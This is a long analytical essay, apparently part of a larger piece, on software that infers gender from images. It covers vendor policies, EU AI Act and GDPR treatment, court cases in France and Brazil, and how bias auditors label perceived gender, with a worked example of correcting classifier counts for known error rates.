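On 21 June 2022, Microsoft removed gender from its Face service for new customers, along with age, smile, facial hair, hair, makeup and emotional state. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft doubts that software can infer emotions reliably, partly because experts don't agree on what an emotion is. Its concern about gender is misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services, and it doesn't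 argue that gender inference is unreliable. Microsoft kept the capability for "controlled accessibility scenarios", such as its Seeing AI app for blind people.

These reasons support different policies. A company worried about misuse can keep the label for a use it considers safe, so Microsoft's exception is consistent with its reasoning. Google's reason, that appearance can't show gender, makes the label unfounded no matter who receives it, so it would apply to Google's other products too. But Gemini 2.5 Flash never refused when Elobaid asked it to label people male or female.

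Microsoft's withdrawal also did not extend to its separate captioning service, which still uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, according to Microsoft's documentation, though developers can switch to "person". Microsoft's *Image Analysis transparency note* tells customers to avoid the service for gender classification, but presents the choice between gendered and neutral captions as a feature for blind users. A developer could search the default captions for gendered words and get a gender label for many pictures, much as researchers did with COCO.

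According to the same note, Microsoft's image search always returns something, even for abstract concepts, such as gender, that don't correspond to images. A search of a photo library for "nonbinary person" would return whichever pictures the model placed closest to those words.

### What Amazon still offers

AWS's *FaceDetail* reference page still lists gender among the attributes that Rekognition can return for a face. Developers have to request it because it isn't returned by default, and the same is true of beards, glasses and apparent emotions.

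AWS puts its warnings about how to use the gender label on a separate page, *Gender*, and they are only advice. A nightclub using the label to decide whom to admit would get the same output as a researcher counting faces in films.

### What VLM providers forbid

When OpenAI released image input for GPT-4, it published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes testing how accurately the model recognised gender, race and age. OpenAI then added refusals for most requests about sensitive traits. The card gives age and race as examples of these traits, but not gender.

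Blind users wanted more information than this caution allowed. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, had 16,000 people testing the model by September 2023. Testers repeatedly asked it to describe their own faces and those of people they met or saw on social media. OpenAI said it was designing a way to describe faces without naming anyone. It left open whether models should infer gender from images at all, and whether blind people should get special consideration.

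OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid classifying people by their biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". The policies don't specify whether gender is one. Read broadly, the rule would stop a shop from using OpenAI's models to sort visitors into men and women by their faces. But OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* uses the EU ban's list of traits that customers may not infer, which omits gender.

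Anthropic's *Usage Policy* uses the same list, but its bans on gender discrimination and on tracking people without their consent would still restrict gender classifiers. The policy allows aggregated or anonymised analysis that doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids using biometrics without legally required consent, so what it allows depends partly on local law.

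These policies govern what customers do, and a model may still write "a woman" in an ordinary caption. They also don't apply to someone who runs another developer's open-weight model, such as Qwen, on their own computer.

### How the EU AI Act treats gender

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to its use. Its rules on biometric categorisation cover software that sorts people by biometric data, such as facial features or the way they walk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain that sorting people by clothes or accessories doesn't count as biometric categorisation. Many gender classifiers respond to both faces and clothes, and none of the Commission's examples covers that combination.

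Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by using their biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership. Gender isn't on the list, so the ban doesn't apply to gender labels. The ban also doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of photographs.

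The Act also classes some systems as high-risk. Companies can sell these, but they have to assess and reduce the risks, make sure the system is accurate enough, and provide for human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 1(b) covers biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics".

The Commission takes this phrase to mean the traits listed in Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. These traits include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not gender. The table shows the results.

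| Use | Treatment under the Act, as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|
| Inferring sexual orientation from a face | Banned |
| Sorting airport passengers by inferred ethnic origin | High-risk |
| Inferring travellers' gender from their faces at a border | Not high-risk in itself |
| Using that gender label to assess the risk a traveller poses | Could be high-risk |
| Inferring a customer's gender to personalise advertising | Not high-risk |
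| Sorting people by hats or scarves | Not biometric categorisation |

In the Commission's advertising example, a system infers gender from how a customer types, not from a photograph. The law firm Hogan Lovells understands the exclusion to cover facial features as well, which fits the border example.

The word "protected" could also be read to cover sex. EU equality law prohibits discrimination based on sex, so it is a protected characteristic in the usual legal sense. The Commission relies on recital 54, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which links the phrase to Article 9(1). A recital can't override the text of a law, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording, and this one explains the provision. The Commission's reading therefore seems more likely to prevail.

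### When the use makes a gender classifier high-risk

A gender classifier can be high-risk because of its purpose. Point 7(b) of Annex III covers systems that assess the risk posed by people entering the EU. If a border agency used the surveillance system Ng and colleagues imagined, which would assign a higher threat level to one gender, point 7(b) could apply. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including targeted job advertisements, so a screen that showed engineering jobs only to people it labelled male could also be high-risk.

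A company can't avoid the rules by splitting such a system into parts. If it combines a gender classifier with a separate risk-scoring program for a listed use, the European Commission would assess them as one system. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose.

But the provider defines the purpose. A general gender label like Amazon's doesn't become high-risk just because a customer could use it to screen job applicants. A customer who builds a screening tool from it may take on the provider's duties instead. Annex III leaves out many uses, such as controlling access to a social network, as the selfie check in *Giggle v Tickle* did.

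### Draft guidelines and a later start date

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also places gender classification for advertising outside the high-risk category. The Commission's draft guidelines were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, and a final version is expected next, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so adoption wouldn't make the Commission's reading binding.

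The Act originally required the duties attached to Annex III to start on 2 August 2026. The drafts refer to a later date, 2 December 2027, proposed in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. On that timetable, the Act's high-risk duties would not apply until the end of 2027, even to a border system that used gender to assess risk.

### Telling people about the camera

Anyone using a gender classifier may have to disclose it even if it isn't high-risk. Article 50 of the Act requires anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for some law enforcement uses. This duty isn't limited to sensitive traits, and recital 16 lists sex and age among the categories such a system might use. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty.

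An advertising screen in an EU shop that guessed gender from faces would therefore normally need a notice. With such a notice, the Norwegian pizzeria's customers would have known about its hidden camera. But a notice doesn't make the gender label accurate, and a passenger who has to use a particular station can't easily avoid a camera there. The Act also exempts features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

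### What data protection law adds

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, sensitive or not. A company that labels such a person's photograph needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. It must also collect no more data than it needs and keep the data accurate.

Whether a gender label is accurate depends on what the company says it means. The *Deldits* case of March 2025 concerned a trans man listed as female in Hungary's asylum register. The EU Court of Justice ruled that authorities must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity and can't demand proof of surgery first. If a company recorded Robin's gender as "male", Robin could similarly argue that the record must be corrected. The company might reply that it had recorded only perceived gender, for which "male" could be accurate. It would then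 have to explain why it needed to store how Robin's gender is perceived.

Some gender labels may also reveal sensitive information indirectly. In 2022 the same court ruled that publishing the name of a person's spouse can amount to processing sensitive data, because it can reveal the person's sexual orientation. Gender labels on the couple in a wedding photograph could reveal it too. The Commission's examples cover gender only on its own, so they don't address this problem.

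### A railway that asked for "Monsieur" or "Madame"

The most relevant EU ruling was about online ticket sales and did not involve cameras. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets, required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that fights discrimination against LGBT people, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint. A French court then referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 9 January 2025.

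The company wanted the titles so that it could address customers in the customary way. The Court held that a title isn't objectively indispensable to a contract for a train journey, since the company could use a polite greeting that doesn't depend on gender. It also found that the company couldn't justify collecting a title from every customer, including those travelling by day, on the grounds that some carriages on night trains may be reserved for one gender.

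The company could still try to rely on a legitimate interest, but it would have to tell customers about that interest when it collected their data, and use only the data that was strictly necessary. It also couldn't rely on the interest if customers' rights outweighed it, and the Court specifically mentioned the risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

The ruling makes it harder to justify using a camera to guess gender for marketing. SNCF Connect asked its customers for their titles, and they could choose the answer. A camera collects similar information for a similar purpose without asking, and it makes more mistakes. An advertiser could reply that the railway stored each title with a customer's name, while the advertiser's screen deletes the picture within a second and doesn't identify the person. That is less intrusive, and the Court didn't have to consider such a case, but the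 advertiser would still have to show why it couldn't alternate between two advertisements.

### Equality law and the pizza advertisement

EU equality law applies to how a business uses the label. A 2004 directive prohibits sex discrimination in access to goods and services, and since 1996 the Court of Justice has treated discrimination against people who undergo gender reassignment as sex discrimination. A shop that charged women more because a camera labelled them female would probably break this law, even if every label were correct.

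However, the directive doesn't apply to the content of advertising. An EU pizzeria could show salad ads to women and meat ads to men without breaching it, although its use of the camera would still have to comply with the AI Act and the GDPR. Job advertisements come under separate employment rules, which prohibit sex discrimination in recruitment.

A business may also offer a service only or mainly to one sex if it has a legitimate aim and its methods are appropriate and necessary. A women's refuge could rely on this exception, but using a face classifier to decide who may enter would be harder to defend as necessary when staff could speak to the person instead.

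### The campaign for a ban

In spring 2021, while the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, dozens of organisations asked it to ban the automatic recognition of gender and sexual orientation. They included the digital rights group Access Now and the LGBT+ group All Out. The organisations argued that software can't determine either trait from someone's appearance, that it would misgender trans and nonbinary people, and that hostile governments could use it to target LGBT people.

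In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities recommended banning the use of biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. The European Parliament included gender in the ban it voted for in June 2023. After negotiations with the member states, the final law kept sexual orientation in the ban but dropped gender.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the high-risk rules don't cover gender inference because Article 9(1) of the GDPR doesn't list gender. The Commission gives only this legal reason and doesn't argue that the inference is accurate or harmless. More generally, it defends keeping the list of high-risk uses short as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems.

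The Act treats emotion recognition much more strictly than gender inference, classifying it as high-risk. The Commission cites serious concerns about its scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person may express them differently at different times. The same is true of how people present their gender. Emotion recognition may still deserve stricter rules because it is more often wrong about most people. But the Commission doesn't make that comparison, so the difference in treatment comes from which traits the legislators listed.

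A ban on all gender inference, without exceptions, could stop image descriptions that tell blind people what sighted people see, along with some of the counts that researchers use to check for bias. Regulating particular uses avoids this and puts the strictest rules where a decision can do the most damage. But it misses harmful uses that nobody thought to list, such as a door camera at a public toilet. Anyone harmed by such a camera would have to discover it and then bring a complaint under privacy or equality law.

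### Advertising screens in the São Paulo metro

Such a complaint has succeeded in Brazil. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, installed platform doors with advertising screens and cameras. Their software estimated passengers' gender, age and emotional reactions to the advertisements. Idec, a consumer organisation, sued, and a court ordered the company to stop collecting the data while the case continued. Access Now supported the lawsuit with an expert opinion on the software's risks for trans people.

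ViaQuatro argued that its cameras detected faces without identifying anyone. In 2021 the court ruled against the company because passengers hadn't consented to the commercial use of their images. The court ordered ViaQuatro to pay R$100,000 in collective damages and not to resume the practice without consent. An appeal court raised the damages to R$500,000 in 2023.

The court could rule for the passengers without deciding whether a face reveals gender. A camera that was perfectly accurate, or that estimated only age, would have had the same legal problem. The ruling therefore protects people from being analysed without their agreement, but it would let an advertiser guess the gender of anyone who consents, even if the guesses are poor. Consent is also difficult to obtain on a platform, because passengers are trying to catch a train and the camera has to film them before the system can check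 whether they have agreed.

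## Using gender labels only for analysis

Researchers who check image collections and AI models for bias also label the gender of people who never agreed to it. They defend this by saying that labels used only for analysis go into statistics about a dataset or a model and don't affect how anyone treats the people in the pictures.

### Why auditors want the labels

Discrimination is often based on perceived gender. An image search engine that ranks men above women has only pictures, with no information about how people identify, so a researcher needs to know what gender people appear to be to detect the bias. For that purpose, "man" may even be the more useful label for Robin, who is nonbinary and has short hair, if the search engine treats Robin's photograph like photographs of men.

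*VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) is a test of this kind, built from 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations. The researchers labelled how masculine or feminine each person looked to them, and chose equal numbers of masculine-looking and feminine-looking people. They then gave six models neutral queries such as "the doctor and their patient" and checked which photographs ranked highest. On average, all six models put slightly more masculine-looking than feminine-looking people in the top five, although the results varied a lot between occupations. The researchers needed the labels to balance the photographs and to count how many people of each group reached the top five.

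If researchers refuse to label anyone, they may end up with no audit. Xiang and colleagues, who built the consent-based collection of 10,318 images, write that a developer who wants to check a model for bias can use scraped datasets that carry legal and ethical risks, use the few limited datasets that people agreed to join, or skip the check.

A wrong label also does less harm in a statistic than in a greeting. If a hotel robot wrongly calls Robin "sir", Robin hears it. One wrong label among millions changes a percentage by too little to notice, and Robin never learns of it, but only if the researchers keep the labels private. Hall and colleagues published theirs with links to the photographs, and they acknowledge that some of the labels may misgender the people pictured.

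### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues used gender labels to test whether models get their biases from their training data, as many researchers assume. They studied LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. The test required a label for every person in the collection, but earlier audits of such collections had covered only samples, faces or captions.

The three VLMs that labelled the sample of 3,000,000 boxes (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) had different training data, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes. The team also shuffled the answer options, because a model may be biased towards a particular letter in a multiple-choice question.

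All three models gave the same answer for about 2.2 million boxes, or 73%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.735, lower than the 0.89 that Garcia and colleagues' human annotators reached on web photographs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Girrbach and colleagues chose boxes that had looked unclear in a trial run for a third of their sample.

They trained a classifier on the agreed labels and used it to label the whole collection. On the boxes held back for testing, it matched the models' labels for 97% of those labelled female and 96% of those labelled male. When two people checked the classifier's labels, the disagreements involved "unclear" and "mixed". For example, the classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, while the checkers had answered "unclear".

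The labels mark about 42% of the boxes as men, 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. Captions describe whole images, so training examples from the collection often pair a word with just one gender.

Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" and "fraud", and found men in the matching images 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict. Among captions that weren't neutral in tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. These figures describe how web pages pair words with pictures, but they don't show whether any particular caption is unfair, since a news site may have good reason to call a man convicted of theft a thief.

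The team then tested whether models reproduce such patterns. For words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the matching pictures in the collection that showed just women or just men, and calculated the share that showed women. They had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion make pictures for each word and calculated women's share again. The correlation between the two shares was 0.80, so a linear fit on the collection's share accounts for about 64% of the variation between words in the generator's share.

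That is strong evidence of a link, but the real link may be weaker because InternVL3 helped to label both sides of the comparison. Its answers helped train the classifier, and it also labelled the generated pictures. If it tends to label people in helmets as men, women will look rare among firefighters on both sides, which raises the correlation. Tests with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, offer a partial check because some used pictures that people had labelled. In those tests, the linear fit was weaker than with pictures from LAION but still accounted for more than half of the variation.

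Girrbach and colleagues give two reasons for using only two gender labels. They argue that visual cues usually suggest "male" or "female" to an observer, whereas picking out nonbinary people would mean interpreting their style, which depends on culture and doesn't reveal identity. They also point out that models and annotators almost never use a nonbinary label. They accept that their choice contributes to erasing nonbinary people from datasets.

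The point about visual cues is reasonable in a study of perceived gender. The label's rarity is a weaker reason to leave it out, because models can also be biased against small groups, and auditors can't find bias against people they don't count.

### Correcting a count for known errors

A count can be accurate even when many of the labels behind it are wrong, provided someone knows how often the software makes each kind of mistake. The correction uses four numbers:

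- p is the true share of women in the collection.
- q is the share of people the software labels female.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of women the software labels female.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of men the software labels male.

The software's "female" labels go to the women it recognises and the men it gets wrong:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving this for p gives the correction:

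p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, each showing one person, and 30% of the people are women. The software has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Men | 210 | 6,790 | 7,000 |
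| Everyone | 2,910 | 7,090 | 10,000 |

The measured share of women is 29.1%. The correction gives (0.291 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.261 / 0.87, or 30%.

Although the corrected share is exactly right, 510 people still have the wrong label, and the formula can't identify them. That is acceptable for a researcher who needs only the share, but a shop or app that used the labels to decide how to treat people would treat all 510 as the wrong gender.

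The uncorrected share was close to the truth only because the software labelled about as many women male as men female. If only 10% of the people were women, the same software would report 11.7%, and 23% of the people it labelled female would be men.

Classification errors are less of a problem for comparisons than for single figures. If Se and Sp are the same for two sets of pictures, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1), here 0.87. The software would measure a real gap of 20 percentage points as 17.4 points, understating the gap but not reversing it. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) makes this kind of comparison when it examines how the gender mix in generated pictures of lawyers changes with the image generator's settings. This still requires software to infer the gender of each lawyer.

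Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to check whether errors could explain a result. Of the LAION boxes labelled male or female, about 45% are female. If the true split were even and the classifier labelled 3% of men female, it would have to label about 12% of women male to produce that figure. The human checkers found no confusion between the two labels in 648 images, so such mistakes probably don't explain the gap. Earlier errors still could explain it, for instance if the detector missed more women than men or the classifier marked more women "unclear".

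### When the correction doesn't work

To estimate Se and Sp, a researcher needs a validated sample of pictures whose correct labels are known from a better source. The sample has to be fairly large. If the software correctly labels 90 of 100 women, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The sample also has to resemble the collection. The 97% and 96% from Girrbach and colleagues' test wouldn't be suitable, because they measure agreement with other models.

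A correction based on the wrong error rates can make a count less accurate. Suppose the software recognises 90% of women overall but only 70% of women firefighters, because it has learned to associate that job with men. Of 10,000 pictures of firefighters, 1,000 show women. The software labels 970 people female (700 women and 270 men), so it reports 9.7%, close to the true 10%. If a researcher corrects this figure using the overall sensitivity of 0.90, the estimate falls to 7.7%. The validated sample would need enough firefighters, and enough people in every other occupation studied, to measure the error rates for each occupation separately.

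Whether p describes perceived or self-reported gender also depends on whether annotators or the people in the pictures labelled the validated sample.

The correction can't estimate the size of a category that the labels lack. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people are nonbinary. The software labels each of them male or female, so the researcher still has only one measured number, q, which isn't enough to determine both the share of women and the share of nonbinary people. If the validated sample records who is nonbinary, the researcher can estimate their share from the sample alone, but the 10,000 automatic labels then add almost nothing to the estimate.

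### What others can do with the labels

Researchers may intend gender labels or a classifier only for analysis, but other people can use them for something else. Girrbach and colleagues therefore share their gender labels and classifier only on request, with people who accept terms that prohibit surveillance, predictive policing and commercial profiling.

But they release their descriptions of individual people publicly, and these often say "a woman" or "a man". Anyone could reconstruct many of the restricted labels by searching for such words. Someone who wants a gender classifier could also use one of the public VLMs that the team started from. The restriction makes misuse less convenient, but it doesn't keep the information private.

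A label attached to a web photograph isn't anonymous either. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) used reverse image search on photographs from ImageNet, an influential computer vision dataset, and easily identified people in revealing pictures. Most were women, and they included teachers and professors. Someone could link a gender label to a name in the same way, which could reveal that a person is trans.

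Some bias tests reward models for recognising gender. In another part of *VISOGENDER*, a model has to choose between "his" and "her" for a person in a picture, such as a doctor. The captioning model BLIP-2 chose correctly 92% of the time when the picture showed one person, but only 60% of the time when it showed two people of different perceived genders, apparently because it mixed up the two people.

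To score well, a model must tell people apart and guess their gender from their appearance. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that doing very well on their test can also be harmful, since it could contribute to surveillance. Their terms forbid using the pictures for training. Although the test is meant to reduce gender bias, it assumes gender is binary, because a model can choose only "his" or "her" and not "their".

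Girrbach and colleagues also worry that millions of automatic labels can become a "seemingly objective ground truth", even though they reproduce the judgments of the people and models they come from. If another team later trains a model on the labels without reading the warnings, the labels will spread the assumptions the audit was meant to study.

### Auditors who call the method flawed

Prabhu and Birhane used two gender classifiers, DEX and InsightFace, in their study of ImageNet, but they criticised such software more strongly than most auditors do. In a footnote, they call gender classification from appearance "scientifically flawed" and warn of a high risk of systematic abuse.

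InsightFace labeled 73,746 people as men, with an estimated average age of 33, and 26,840 as women, with an estimated average age of 26. Critics could fairly ask why anyone should believe these numbers if the method is flawed.

Classification errors can't easily explain a gap this large. Women make up 26.7% of the people InsightFace labelled. To get that figure from a balanced collection, it would have to label 47% of the women as men and no men as women. Even the most lopsided model that Pew Research Center described, which was right about 93% of men and 60% of women, would have labelled 33.5% of the people in a balanced collection as women. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that ImageNet shows more people who look like men, though the exact ratio is uncertain. Even the number of people depends on the software. DEX counted 132,201 people in the training pictures, while InsightFace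 counted 97,678.

The two positions are compatible, because a method can be unfit for deciding anyone's gender and still be good enough to show a gap of nearly three to one. The footnote would have been more useful if it had made that distinction, since "scientifically flawed" on its own seems to apply to the audit too.

Besides counting, Prabhu and Birhane used the labels to help find harmful pictures. They combined gender and age estimates with a nudity detector to choose which categories to search by hand. They found about 60 harmful pictures, including some taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic ones from beaches. Strict analysis-only use would not allow singling out individual pictures, but the aim was to protect the women in them.

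### Asking the people in the pictures

Researchers can avoid guessing people's gender by using self-reported labels. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) presented Casual Conversations, the video collection that Elobaid later used to test AI models. Its 3,011 paid participants, recorded in five US cities, gave their own age and gender. For gender, they could choose "male", "female" or "other", or decline to answer.

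The researchers used the collection to examine five programs that detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos. The programs' precision differed much more by skin tone than by gender. Annotators judged the participants' skin tone for this comparison, but nobody had to guess their gender. Only 0.1% of the participants, or about three people, chose "other", which is far too few to show whether a program works for people in that group.

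*Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) describes the collection's user agreement, which lets researchers measure how well a model performs for each gender. This covers much of what auditors need. The agreement also forbids the most obvious misuse, which is developing a model that predicts the gender labels.

Xiang and colleagues' collection, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), covers far more countries. The team, mostly from Sony AI, asked for pronouns because people usually share these in public, while gender identity can be sensitive, especially for people in gender minorities. Reviewers could question a participant's answer about a visible feature such as eye colour, but were told not to question pronouns. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment.

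Self-reported pronouns can reveal mistakes that annotators' labels would hide. When Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, it often misgendered people whose hair didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as people with long hair who use "he". An annotator might have made the same mistake and marked CLIP's answer correct. CLIP also gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", perhaps because it treats men as the default. BLIP-2 got the pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

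The main obstacle is cost. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images, then rejected almost two-thirds of them for poor quality, faulty consent forms or other problems. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. At their average price of $10.75 an image, collecting 107.5 million images, the number in LAION with labelled people, would cost about $1.2 billion.

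Payment can also attract fraud. The team removed 3,848 images because they suspected the people submitting them weren't the people pictured. If so, the pronouns recorded as self-reported were actually guessed by someone else.

A new dataset, however well funded, can't show who appears in an old one. Developers can use FHIBE to check whether a model works equally well for people who use different pronouns, but they can't use it to find out how many women are in LAION-400M. Researchers can't contact everyone in LAION to ask, so they have to either infer gender or leave that question unanswered.

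### Auditing without gender labels

Researchers who study image generators can also avoid guessing gender, because they control what the generators draw. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stable Bias* that the people in generated pictures are fictional and have no inherent gender, so there is no true label to find. They compared three generators by grouping pictures that looked alike.

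The researchers first wrote 68 prompts that combined words for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or "person", and generated 2,040 pictures from them. A VLM turned each picture into a list of numbers that reflected the person's appearance, and an algorithm sorted the lists into 24 clusters. The researchers then generated pictures of people in 146 occupations and checked which clusters these pictures fell into. If nearly all the pictures of one occupation fall into a few clusters, the generator is producing a narrow range of people for that occupation.

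A cluster isn't a gender label, since it can contain images from prompts with different gender words. The method can also detect differences that labeling each image "male" or "female" would miss. But to learn whether a generator draws too few women, a reader has to check which prompts produced the images in each cluster, which means relying on the gender words again.

Luccioni and colleagues also counted gendered words in automatic captions of the pictures. One captioning model used such words for almost 98% of the pictures. Of the gendered captions for pictures from the generator DALL·E 2, about 20% mentioned a woman, although women make up 47% of the workforce in the occupations studied. The researchers treat the captions as one piece of evidence and not as the truth about the pictures, but this result still relies on software that assigns genders.

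Researchers can also compare counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one respect. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares neutral prompts with versions that mention a man or a woman. In all three versions of Stable Diffusion tested, the text representation of a neutral prompt was closer to that of the masculine prompt than to that of the feminine one. This lean towards male was present before the model generated an image, so the researchers could detect it without labelling anyone in a picture.

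Researchers can do something similar with images. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the colour of a construction worker's hat and measured how a model's associations shifted. Someone testing a hiring tool could lengthen an applicant's hair in a photograph and see whether the score changes. If it does, the tool is responding to hair length, whatever the applicant's gender.

This is probably the most direct evidence of discrimination by appearance, but the researcher has to decide which changes count as masculine or feminine, and an editing program may alter the face along with the hair. Like the clusters, the pairs can't show how many women a collection of photographs contains.

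### Conditions for responsible use

Analysis-only labels are therefore easiest to justify when a researcher needs to know who appears in an existing collection, and harder to justify when self-reported data or paired images could answer the question. These teams' practices suggest some conditions for researchers who do infer gender.

An audit report should call what it measures "perceived gender". Hall and colleagues write "perceived gender presentation" and describe people as masculine or feminine instead of male or female, because they had no contact with the people in the pictures. Specific wording also helps with validation, because readers of a study that refers only to "gender" can't tell whether to check its labels against annotators' impressions or people's own answers.

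The labels should include "unclear" to avoid forced guesses, and the audit should publish how often that label occurs. In LAION-400M, 23% of the bounding boxes were labeled either "mixed" or "unclear". Reporting a separate figure for each label lets readers see how much of the collection the comparison between men and women leaves out.

Researchers should publish group statistics rather than labels for individuals. The early audit *Auditing ImageNet* (2019) presented estimates of apparent age and gender for each image. Prabhu and Birhane instead released gender figures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These figures are much harder to use against anyone pictured.

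Small groups need care because a statistic about a group of one person is a label for that person. When Xiang and colleagues divided FHIBE by pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone together, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, and some had only one. They compared the best- and worst-served groups using only those with at least ten people. They set this minimum to get reliable results, but it also protects privacy.

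Finally, researchers should restrict access to individual labels and trained classifiers, forbid their use for training gender classifiers, and apply the same limits to captions that mention gender. They can't rely on the EU's AI Act for this, because it doesn't ban such labelling.

Hall and colleagues also let people in the dataset's photographs correct a label or ask for their picture to be removed. This gives the final say to the person pictured, who knows the right label, but only if they find out that they are in the dataset. Many of the pictures came from stock-photo sites and Google Image Search, and most of the people in those pictures will probably never find out.
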